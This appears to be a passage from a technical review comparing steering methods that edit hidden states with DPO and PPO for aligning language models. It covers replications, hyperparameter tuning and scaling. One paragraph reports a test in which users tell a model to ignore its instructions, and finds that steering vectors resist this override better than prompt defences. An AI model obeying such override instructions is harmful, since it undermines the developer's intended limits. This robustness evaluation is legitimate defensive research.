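For general preference training, it isn't clear that the hidden states contribute anything. FPO differs from DPO in both its per-token averaging and its feature term $\delta$. SimPO, which has the averaging but no SAE, scores within about a point of FPO on both benchmarks. The comparison lacks a baseline that removes $\delta$ from FPO.

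## Do the results hold when other groups rerun them or use larger models?

Almost all the favourable results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on fairly small models. Outsiders might get worse results, because the inventors of a method know best how to run it. Also, an edit that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

RAHF has held up better than RE-Control, which lost to DPO when another group reran it. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran RAHF, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval on all three models they tested, but they used only 250 preference pairs and their DPO runs were weak. There is much less evidence about whether the results hold for larger models. Researchers have steered models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the main comparisons with DPO stop at 9 billion.

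### How DSPA chooses which features to turn down

Wedgwood and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon ran RAHF as a baseline for their own method, DSPA, which they released in March 2026. DSPA finds and turns down the SAE features that tend to appear in rejected responses. It uses one SAE at an early layer to read the prompt and another at a late layer to make the edits.

For each preference pair, the early SAE shows which features are unusually common in the prompt. The late SAE shows how often each output feature is active in the two responses. Suppose a feature for filler phrases is active on 10% of the tokens in the chosen response and 25% of those in the rejected one. The difference, −0.15, then counts toward that feature's score for prompts of this kind. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives a table

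$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g(x_k)\,\Delta\tilde{\rho}_k^{\top},$$

where $g(x_k)$ has a 1 for each feature that is unusually common in prompt $x_k$ and a 0 for every other feature, and $\Delta\tilde{\rho}_k$ lists the chosen-minus-rejected differences. A strongly negative entry $A_{ij}$ means that output feature $j$ tends to accompany rejected responses when the prompt contains feature $i$.

For each new prompt, DSPA takes the prompt's 32 most common features, adds up their rows of the table, and selects the 16 output features with the lowest totals. At every token, it subtracts a fifth of the strongest feature's current value from each of those 16, stopping at zero. If the strongest feature is at 50, DSPA subtracts 10, so a selected feature at 25 falls to 15 and one at 6 falls to zero.

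### RAHF and DPO with 250 preference pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues kept several parts of RAHF's original set-up. They started from models fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback, and left RAHF's steering strength at 5. They ran only the SCIT variant of RAHF. To test how the methods perform with little data, they used the same 250 of about 61,000 pairs for both RAHF and DPO.

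| Model and test | Starting model | DPO, 250 pairs | RAHF-SCIT, 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, AlpacaEval | 17.54 | 15.42 | 19.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MT-Bench | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 47.9 | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 21.12 | 16.52 | 22.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MT-Bench | 4.39 | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 60.0 | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 13.47 | 16.84 | 23.48 |
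| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 4.12 | 4.34 | 4.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 |

RAHF beats DPO on AlpacaEval by 3.7, 6.1 and 6.6 points across three models. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a score in this range is about 1.4 points, so the 6.1- and 6.6-point leads are unlikely to be due to chance. On MT-Bench, RAHF scores higher than DPO on the two larger models and lower on Gemma-2-2B.

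This result should raise confidence in RAHF for two reasons. First, Wedgwood and colleagues wanted DSPA to do well and had no obvious interest in whether RAHF or DPO came second, so their ordering of those two is less suspect than one from RAHF's inventors would be. Second, they used a steering strength that Liu and colleagues chose for LLaMA2, and RAHF still beat DPO on AlpacaEval on three newer models. That makes it less likely that the original result depended on fitting the strength to one model and one test.

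The DPO runs were easy to beat, though. DPO lowered both Gemma models' AlpacaEval scores, which accounts for 2.1 points of RAHF's 3.7-point lead over DPO on the 2B model and 4.6 points of its 6.1-point lead on the 9B model. Even a simple fixed steering direction, computed from the same 250 pairs, beat DPO in five of the six comparisons on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

The likely reason is that DPO had very little training. Wedgwood and colleagues trained it for one pass through the pairs, which would be about 16 weight updates if they used 16 pairs per update, as Kong and colleagues did. A developer with only 250 pairs would probably go through them several times.

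The best evidence for RAHF is its result on Qwen3-8B, because DPO did improve that model. RAHF raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.0 points, compared with 3.4 for DPO, and did not lower the MMLU score.

On the Gemma models, RAHF scored about 2 points below DPO on MMLU. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 5 points lower on the 2B model and 4 points lower on the 9B model. Liu and colleagues saw no such losses on LLaMA2. A steering strength of 5 may be too high for Gemma, particularly the 2B model, where RAHF also scored below the starting model on MT-Bench.

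It is also unclear how much training RAHF received. Wedgwood and colleagues list 64 passes through the data for the first stage, which teaches the model to tell good responses from bad, but their cost estimate assumes two. For the second stage, which fits the hidden states, they list 450 updates before scaling down for smaller datasets, but the formula in their cost estimate would give only five for 250 pairs. If they ran only five, most of RAHF's improvement may have come from the first stage, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

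### Why this isn't a replication

A replication would test whether RAHF still beats DPO when both are trained on the full dataset. Wedgwood and colleagues trained DPO on all of it but report RAHF results only for training on small subsets. They also used different models and a different AlpacaEval judge from Liu and colleagues. These changes help test whether the result generalises, but they make a failure harder to interpret. RAHF's loss on one MT-Bench comparison could come from the model, the judge or the lack of data.

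The closest available substitute is to compare RAHF trained on 250 pairs with DPO trained on the full dataset, since Wedgwood and colleagues evaluated both in the same way. On AlpacaEval, RAHF scores 3.3 points higher than DPO on Gemma-2-2B and 5.3 higher on Gemma-2-9B, but 1.1 lower on Qwen3-8B. On MT-Bench, DPO scores higher on all three models, by 0.4 to 1.0 points out of ten.

Using 250 pairs may understate the performance of RAHF as well as DPO. In tests with different dataset sizes on Gemma-2-2B, RAHF's MT-Bench score dropped sharply as the number of pairs fell toward 100.

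### DSPA and DPO as the data grow

DSPA's own results are a warning against generalising from 250 pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues ran both DSPA and DPO at each size:

| Model and test | Starting model | DPO, 250 pairs | DPO, all pairs | DSPA, 250 pairs | DSPA, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, AlpacaEval | 17.54 | 15.42 | 15.82 | 16.81 | 19.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MT-Bench | 3.91 | 3.91 | 4.36 | 3.95 | 4.39 |
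| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 21.12 | 16.52 | 17.39 | 21.27 | 20.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MT-Bench | 4.39 | 4.10 | 5.05 | 4.82 | 5.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 13.47 | 16.84 | 24.60 | 18.20 | 17.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 4.12 | 4.34 | 5.52 | 4.69 | 4.86 |

With 250 pairs, DSPA beats DPO in all six rows, but with all the pairs, each method wins three. DPO improves in every row as the data grow, by nearly 8 points on AlpacaEval for Qwen3-8B, while DSPA gains little on the two larger models and drops slightly on AlpacaEval. This fits how DSPA works, since more pairs barely change the averages in its table once they have settled, whereas gradient training can keep using new examples.

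On MT-Bench, DSPA and full-data DPO are within 0.03 of each other on both Gemma models. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a difference that small isn't meaningful, and Wedgwood and colleagues themselves advise caution about small gaps. On Qwen3-8B, however, DSPA's improvement is about half of DPO's on MT-Bench and 39% of DPO's on AlpacaEval.

DSPA probably looks worst on Qwen because DPO trained best there. Wedgwood and colleagues used a single, lightly tuned DPO recipe (learning rate $5\times10^{-6}$, $\beta = 0.1$), which raised Qwen's AlpacaEval score by 11 points but lowered the scores of both Gemma models. If someone found a recipe that worked as well on Gemma as this one did on Qwen, DSPA's ties on Gemma would very likely become losses.

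DSPA's settings got more attention. Wedgwood and colleagues justify its layers, steering strength and number of features with experiments on Gemma, scored on MT-Bench by a cheaper judge. The main MT-Bench results use the same 80 questions, so DSPA's scores there on Gemma may be slightly too high.

DSPA doesn't seem to depend on UltraFeedback. Wedgwood and colleagues rebuilt the table using 1,000 pairs from each of two other preference datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and the edited Gemma models scored about the same on MT-Bench.

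### Most of the steered features concern discourse and style

DSPA edits features that people can roughly describe, so it also helps show what models learn from preference data. Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5-mini categorize the 50 features that DSPA turns down most on Gemma-2-9B. It classified 34 as discourse, meaning language that manages a conversation instead of conveying its content, and 5 as content. In a random sample of 50 features, 15 were about discourse and 18 about content. The features most associated with chosen responses were also mainly about discourse.

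The most strongly reduced feature represents filler phrases. Others near the top represent polite openings and first-person statements. Only one feature in the set is directly about safety, although it ranks second.

Changes like these can still affect whether an answer is useful. One MT-Bench question asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. The starting model explains how it would write the post ("I would start by briefly summarizing my trip"), while with DSPA it writes the post.

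The descriptions deserve some scepticism because no human systematically checked them, and GPT-5-mini's description of a feature can change with the SAE. It described the safety feature as responding to illegal or harmful activities in the SAE that Wedgwood and colleagues had fine-tuned, but to hedging and expressions of uncertainty in the original SAE. However, fine-tuning may have actually changed what the feature responds to.

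FSRL, also trained on UltraFeedback, relied more on layout and less on conversational phrasing than DSPA did, but both methods' edits have more to do with how the model presents an answer than with its knowledge. If UltraFeedback mostly teaches presentation, a small edit could plausibly capture much of it. That would help explain why DSPA nearly tied with DPO on Gemma, but it would be a poor reason to expect similar ties on data that teach facts or reasoning. However, the analysis covers only what DSPA changes, and Qwen clearly learned something from DPO on the full data that DSPA did not capture.

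### Using a method as a baseline and testing its claims

Researchers who rerun someone else's method usually do it to show that their own is better. They have a reason to get the code working but not to tune the method carefully, so a bad score in their papers is weak evidence against it, and a good score is fairly strong evidence for it. They also often leave out the baseline that the original paper claimed to match.

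Other groups have rerun BiPO several times without testing whether it matches DPO. *YaPO* (2026) compares a new steering method with BiPO and three other baselines for adapting Gemma-2-2B to different cultures, but not with DPO. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compare BiPO with their own training objective and refer readers to the original BiPO paper for a comparison with DPO. Zhang and colleagues did include DPO when they ran BiPO, but they only used downloaded DPO models.

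The two best independent tests are the ones that also trained a DPO model on the same data. *Pref-CTRL* reran RE-Control, and DPO won 11 of 12 comparisons. Wedgwood and colleagues ran RAHF on a small dataset, and their results favoured RAHF. None of the outside groups ran PaLRS.

RAHF's creators also submitted results for a Mistral-7B model trained with RAHF to the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, and reported that it was the best 7-billion-parameter model there at the time. The leaderboard uses the same prompts for every model, which makes the scores easier to compare. But the entry isn't a replication, because RAHF's creators trained the model themselves. It also doesn't show how the same Mistral model would have done with well-tuned DPO.

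The RAHF code and data split are public, so anyone with a few GPUs could run RAHF and several DPO configurations on the full dataset to check whether the original claim holds.

### Steering and prompting on larger models

The best evidence on larger models comes from concept steering, which means getting a model to work a given concept into its answers. *AxBench* (2025) benchmarks this task. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees", which the model has to mention even if the instruction has nothing to do with apples.

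A model judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, which weights low scores more heavily than an ordinary average does. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer that never mentions the concept gets 0.

Wu and colleagues used *AxBench* to test their training objective, RePS, on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. RePS can train either a steering vector or a LoRA. They trained each of these edits on 72 pairs in which the preferred response mentions the concept, and compared RePS with a prompt, written by another language model, that asks for the concept. The 2B and 9B models each have two sets of concepts, taken from SAE features at different layers.

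| Model and concept set | Prompting | BiPO vector | RePS vector | RePS LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | not reported | 1.230 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | not reported | 1.269 | 0.982 |

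The RePS vector works better on larger models, but so does prompting. On its better set of concepts, the vector scores 8% above prompting on the 2B model, about 17% below it on the 9B model, and roughly the same amount below it on the 12B and 27B models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the two largest models belong to a newer generation, and Wu and colleagues tested them on fewer concepts and let them write longer answers.

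Steering does have the advantage of being harder for users to override than a prompt, and this matters more with larger models. Wu and colleagues also used vectors to keep a concept out of the answers, and then had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. On the 27B model, the RePS vector scored 0.734 against this attack, compared with 0.275 for the better of two prompting defences. Larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to disregard earlier ones, but a user's instructions can't remove an edit to the hidden states. Without an attack, prompting was still better at keeping concepts out.

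The last two columns give the most relevant comparison between hidden-state methods and DPO. Wu and colleagues trained a vector, which edits hidden states, and a LoRA, which changes the weights, on the same pairs with the same preference loss. They gave each the same number of tuning runs, 72 on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. The LoRA does better on the 2B model, but the vector does clearly better on the 12B and 27B models. This is a good result for hidden-state editing at a size where DPO comparisons are scarce. But Wu and colleagues say a more thorough search might have improved the LoRA. Their LoRA was also small, with rank 4 on four layers.

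### Why concept steering is only indirect evidence

Mentioning apple trees is a narrow task that suits a fixed vector, as was answering from a passage in BiPO. A vector that works for this task in a 27-billion-parameter model could still be much worse than DPO at general preference alignment.

The two tasks also reward opposite kinds of training. In preference alignment, staying close to the starting model is usually good, because it prevents the collapse that FSRL suffered. In concept steering, the desired answer is one that the starting model would almost never give. Wu and colleagues think this is why BiPO does so badly on *AxBench*, since its loss measures every change relative to the starting model. RePS removes that anchor and gives extra weight to unlikely answers. For a response $y_c$ with the concept and an ordinary response $y$, training raises

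$$\frac{\beta^{+}}{|y_c|}\log p_v(y_c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid x),\qquad \beta^{+}=\max\left(\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_c\mid x)},\,1\right),$$

where $p_v$ is the model with the vector added, $p$ is the model without it, and $|y|$ is the length of $y$. If the log-probability of the ordinary answer is −30 and that of the answer about apple trees is −70, then $\beta^{+}$ is 40. BiPO's poor scores are thus a reason not to use it for making a model talk about apple trees, and they count for little against it as a way to make a model more helpful.

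The same goes for the low scores of SAEs. On the first set of concepts for the 2B model, steering with a single SAE feature scored 0.177, while steering with a vector made by averaging scored 0.297. But in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got SAEs close to the benchmark's LoRA score by using labelled data to choose and describe the features. DSPA also uses labelled data to choose its features. The choice evidently matters, because when Wedgwood and colleagues steered one fixed set of SAE features for every prompt, all three models scored below their starting points on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

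### BiPO on Gemini

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind also tested BiPO on commercial models, training vectors to make Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro choose true answers on TruthfulQA. At first the vectors raised accuracy by more than 10 points without much loss of other abilities. But an updated version of Gemini learned far better from examples in its prompt, and the vectors no longer beat prompting. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result "largely negative".

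On the updated Flash model, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%. Putting 256 example questions in the prompt reached 95%, and a LoRA did at least as well, though the gap is small for a single-vector edit. But the vector made the updated model slightly worse at free-form answers.

They also found that training a steering vector with DPO's loss had about the same effect as training one with BiPO's. This shows only that BiPO's two-directional loss made little difference, not that steering matches DPO fine-tuning on a large model.

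This is one project on one multiple-choice test, and Turner and Kurzeja came to doubt whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all. But it shows how an advantage over prompting can disappear with a routine model update. Wedgwood and colleagues' results hint at the same problem. On Gemma-2-9B, adding an instruction to the prompt scored 22.51 on AlpacaEval, higher than DSPA or DPO, although it lowered the score on the other two models.

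### The largest model in each comparison

| Method | Who ran it | Largest model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF | Its creators | 7B (LLaMA2 and Mistral) | DPO on both, PPO on LLaMA2 |
| RAHF | Wedgwood and colleagues | 9B (Gemma 2) | DPO |
| RE-Control | Its creators | 7B (Vicuna) | PPO and DPO |
| RE-Control | Ashrafi and colleagues | 8B (Hermes 3) | DPO |
| PaLRS | Its creators | 8B (Llama) | DPO and SimPO |
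| CAST, BiPO and LoReFT | Zhang and colleagues | 8B (Llama 3) | DPO |
| FSRL | Its creators | 9B (Gemma 2) | SimPO |
| FPO | Its creators | 9B (Gemma 2) | DPO and SimPO |
| DSPA | Its creators | 9B (Gemma 2) | DPO |
| RePS | Its creators | 27B (Gemma 3) | Prompting and LoRA |
| BiPO | Turner and Kurzeja | Gemini 1.5 Pro (size not public) | Prompting |

The comparisons with DPO in this table go up to 9 billion parameters, and those with PPO go up to 7 billion. Within that range, hidden-state methods show no sign of falling behind as models grow. In the small-data rerun, RAHF's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval was larger on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B. PaLRS's lead over the better of DPO and SimPO grew with model size on maths but disappeared at 8 billion parameters on code.

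The choice of model family seems to matter more than model size. On MT-Bench, DSPA matches DPO on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model but scores well below it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Results vary too much between models of similar size to extrapolate to a model ten times larger.

Hidden-state edits can be trained on large models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes BiPO vectors that increase or decrease how much Llama 3.1 70B seeks a relationship with the user. The researchers tried nine layers and found that the middle ones worked best, as in smaller models. They were studying how people respond to such a model, so they didn't need to know whether DPO would have changed it more effectively. A natural next experiment would be to train the same model with DPO on the same pairs, though this would still test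 only one trait.

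## How much do RLHF and DPO gain from careful tuning?

Most hidden-state papers compare their method with a single configuration of DPO or PPO. Researchers who study DPO and PPO themselves have measured how much tuning can improve such runs.

RLHF and DPO can improve a lot with careful tuning. Settings alone can determine whether DPO improves a model or damages it, and the reported leads of hidden-state methods are small compared with the difference between good and bad settings. A lead of three or four points over one DPO run is therefore weak evidence about DPO in general, although a tuned run would not necessarily have won in any particular paper.

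### Learning rate and beta

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied it together with DPO's $\beta$ in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, keeping the SFT model and the preference data the same. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used language models to judge the chat responses.

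They report chat quality as Elo, the rating scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 settings were 295 points apart, so the best would beat the worst about 84% of the time. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points. If that figure is for the best setting, the SFT model would beat the worst DPO model in about two comparisons out of three. None of the settings was unreasonable, and the nine they tried on every model differ by at most a factor of four in learning rate and in $\beta$.

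For comparison, RAHF's best lead over DPO on AlpacaEval with LLaMA2 converts to about 53 Elo points, less than a fifth of the gap between the best and worst settings. The conversion is rough because the models, data and judges differ. RAHF's DPO run was also decent, so it had less room to improve than a bad run. Even so, moderately better DPO settings could have erased the lead.

Copying good settings from another project doesn't remove the need for tuning. The setting that Mahadik and colleagues would have chosen from results on the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of nine on the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over eleven benchmarks. When they switched the preference data to UltraFeedback, the previous best settings for the two largest models came last. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, also reports needing much higher learning rates than an earlier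 recipe for Llama 3.1.

Using the same settings for both methods doesn't tune them equally either. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a new variant with DPO on Llama 3 8B, using settings from Zephyr, an earlier chat model built on Mistral. This isolates the effect of changing the loss, as intended, but doesn't show which method would perform better if each had its own best settings.

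### Was beta too high in the hidden-state papers?

Studies that searched for a good $\beta$ tended to end up with a low one. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs and chose 0.01. Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall results at 0.01, the lowest value they tried, on every model size with their main dataset. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, tried five values between 0.01 and 0.5 and found that high ones did significant harm. Three of the hidden-state comparisons used 0.1:

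| DPO run by | Model | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.01 | Three values of each |
| Mahadik and colleagues, best for chat | Qwen3 4B | $4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.01 | Grid |
| Kong and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | One setting reported |
| Ashrafi and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, Hermes 3 8B | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | One setting reported |
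| Wedgwood and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen3 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | Limited search |

The learning rates aren't directly comparable, because some of these runs used LoRA, which usually needs higher rates. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is a common default and may suit some of these models, but it tends to keep a model closer to its reference than 0.01 does. A lower $\beta$ is therefore the first thing to try if these DPO runs seem to have changed the models too little.

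The number of passes through the data also matters. Ivison and colleagues trained for three passes at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Yin and colleagues used the same rate but trained for only one pass in their comparison of FPO with DPO.

### Data and the starting model

The choice of preference data can matter as much as the settings. Ivison and colleagues ran one DPO recipe on 14 preference datasets, starting each time from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. The model's average score over their tests was 56.8 before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterwards. Three datasets lowered the score. UltraFeedback raised it most, by 4.2 points, while HH-RLHF raised it by 1.3.

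These results make RE-Control's comparisons with DPO less informative. Both groups that ran the comparisons used HH-RLHF, and the only other dataset was SHP, whose successor, SHP-2, gave Tülu 2 a gain of only 0.1. If DPO gains little from a dataset, it is easier to match on that dataset. A larger dataset isn't always better, though. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a curated mixture that beat larger individual datasets under the same DPO procedure.

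More data does seem to help when its quality stays the same. Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on random samples from one pool of preference pairs. The SFT model won 8.8% of Arena-Hard comparisons against GPT-3.5, and a default DPO run on 10,000 pairs won 11.6%. Allowing longer texts in training raised this to 12.7%, and also using 100,000 pairs raised it to 14.9%. Together, the two changes more than doubled DPO's gain over the SFT model. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so either step alone could be noise.

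Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first can help DPO a great deal. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs, so if the model rarely writes anything like them, changing their relative probabilities may have little effect on what it does write. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a dataset of safety preferences. DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a general instruction-tuned model, and 71.8% when the researchers first fine-tuned that model on the dataset's safe responses. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the figure to 80.8%.

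Better SFT can also raise a whole recipe's score even when DPO adds little. On MT-Bench, a Gemma 2B model trained with Zephyr-style SFT and DPO scored 4.13. Yu and colleagues' model, trained with their own SFT and DPO, scored 6.58, but it had already reached 6.37 before DPO. A hidden-state method could start from the same SFT model, so better SFT affects a comparison only if one of the methods starts without it.

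RAHF's DPO baseline may have started from one model and used a different one, fine-tuned on the chosen responses, as its reference. When Yu and colleagues tested this setup, their model scored 13.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 12.7% for the usual setup, so the mismatch probably didn't weaken RAHF's baseline much.

CAST came within 2 points of a DPO-trained model on summarisation. That model belongs to the LION family, released by Yu and colleagues, whose core DPO mixture of 264,000 pairs was 28% summary preferences, about nine times as many as CAST used. This makes CAST's result more impressive than it would be against a model with no such training.

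### Offline and online preference training

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of responses, usually written by other models. PPO is online, because the model writes new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them. Online training therefore gives feedback on the model's current mistakes.

Xu and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong offline. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained model gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

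$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss is at its minimum when $b=0$, whatever $a$ is. A model that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody judged the third response to be good. PPO's KL penalty rules this out because it becomes infinite if the model writes a response that the reference model never would.

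The example is extreme, because a real reference model gives every response some probability and training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. But it shows why the DPO loss can be a poor predictor of how good the finished model is. Mahadik and colleagues found that the setting with the lowest validation loss performed, on average, about halfway between the best and worst settings.

Developers can also run DPO on the model's own responses. They sample several responses to each prompt, use a reward model to pick the best and worst, train on those pairs, and repeat if they wish. Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, scoring the results with a reward model not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, ordinary DPO 0.611, DPO on the model's own responses 0.678, and PPO 0.718. Switching to self-generated data therefore closed more than half of the gap between ordinary DPO and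 PPO.

Yu and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding 10,000 self-generated pairs to the 10,000 offline pairs they had already trained their model on. It reached 14.6% on Arena-Hard, about the same as with 100,000 offline pairs. Chat improved but scores on knowledge and reasoning didn't change, which makes sense if the model is only choosing among responses it could already write.

RE-Control also learns from the model's own responses, so it is closer to online training than to ordinary DPO. A matched baseline would train DPO on the same kind of responses, labeled by RE-Control's reward model. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Ashrafi and colleagues ran this baseline, so when DPO beat RE-Control, it did so without information that RE-Control had.

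DPO can also prepare a model for later training. *Olmo 3* (2025) got its best overall results from SFT, then DPO on pairs with a large quality gap between the two responses, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Starting reinforcement learning from the DPO model worked better than starting it from the SFT model. On tests that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval, the model that started from DPO often kept its lead.

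### What PPO needs

PPO has more ways to go wrong. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version and added three changes in turn. They measured a 7-billion-parameter model's reward on HH-RLHF and the share of introductory programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved on the APPS benchmark.

| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 |
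| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 |

The advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better a token turned out than expected, and normalising it keeps the updates at a similar scale. Larger batches make each update less noisy by averaging over more responses. The moving reference slowly follows the model being trained, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

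On code, these details determined whether PPO improved performance or seriously harmed it, but on dialogue, basic PPO achieved 94% of the final gain. This is mildly reassuring about the PPO run that Kong and colleagues compared with RE-Control on HH-RLHF, since an ordinary implementation may achieve most of the possible gain on that dataset.

PPO also works better when it trains on responses the model wrote recently. Ivison and colleagues sped up PPO by collecting responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, while still updating on 64 at a time. The model had therefore changed by the time the later updates used its responses, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling more responses and using more of them in each update recovered half of the drop.

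The best KL penalty depends on the reward model. Lowering the penalty caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but performance held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest penalty, even as maths scores fell. A researcher who tuned PPO on AlpacaEval alone would therefore choose a penalty that makes the model worse at other tasks.

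Improving the reward model had little effect on the language model trained with it. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model's average score fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. Using the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised that average only to 62.8, mostly because of higher maths scores.

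Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on all five datasets they compared, by 0.7 points on average, when both methods were tuned and trained on the same labelled data. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, its overall lead was 1.2 points. RAHF's PPO baseline was trained on the same dataset but finished 39 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval, so it fell far short of what PPO can do.

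Xu and colleagues report a bigger advantage for PPO, but they put their effort into improving PPO. Their DPO model solved no problems on competitive programming tasks and wrote meaningless snippets of code, which looks like a broken run. On HH-RLHF, where DPO worked, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If those are counts from 100 prompts, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

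Output-based methods can still perform differently after tuning. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) write in *SimPO* that tuning is crucial for every offline method they tested, and they tuned the baselines as well as their own method. Their Mistral model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.4 after SFT, 15.1 after DPO and 21.5 after SimPO. A hidden-state method that matched tuned DPO on that benchmark would still be about 6 points behind SimPO. On MT-Bench, however, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO and SimPO tied at 7.3.

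### Nine tries against one

Unequal tuning can create a lead between two methods that are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries $k$ settings that all have the same true score $\mu$, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The best of the measured scores will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(X_1,\dots,X_k)\right]=\mu+c_k s,$$

where $c_k$ is 0 for one try, about 0.85 for three and about 1.49 for nine. On AlpacaEval, $s$ is around 1.5 points. A researcher who tries nine settings of a new method, tries one setting of DPO, and reports the best of each will therefore find an average lead of about 2.2 points for the new method. With three tries for DPO, the lead shrinks to about 1 point.

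The noise isn't fully independent, because every setting is tested on the same prompts. If the settings share half of the noise variance, the 2.2-point bonus falls to about 1.6 points. Smaller tests make the bonus larger. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), one DPO variant's win rate against DPO has a 95% interval from 45.8% to 58.7%, which implies an $s$ of about 3.3 points. Independent noise of that size would give the best of nine tries an average bonus of 4.9 points. The paper warns that its intervals don't adjust for choosing among settings.

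Settings usually differ in quality, and then most of the advantage from trying more of them is real. Suppose the true scores of possible settings have a standard deviation of 4 points, with the same measurement noise of 1.5. The best of nine settings will measure about 6.3 points above one picked at random. About 5.6 of those points are true improvement and 0.8 are luck. Testing the winner on new prompts removes the luck but leaves the 5.6 points, which come from the tuning and not from the method. The gain over a published default would usually be smaller, because a default should do better than a random setting.

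The same arithmetic applies to the 295-point Elo gap, because Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, and the best and worst of 16 equally good settings would still differ by luck. But luck alone would produce a gap that large only if the noise had a standard deviation of about 84 points, nearly half of DPO's gain, so most of the gap probably comes from the settings.

### Methods that need less tuning

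Defenders of hidden-state methods can reply that a developer with one afternoon and one GPU won't test nine settings. If a method works well at its default settings and DPO doesn't, the method is better for that developer. Researchers who work on preference training also see tuning as a burden. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as unavoidable and often resource-intensive, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's two hard-to-set parameters with one that developers can calculate from the data.

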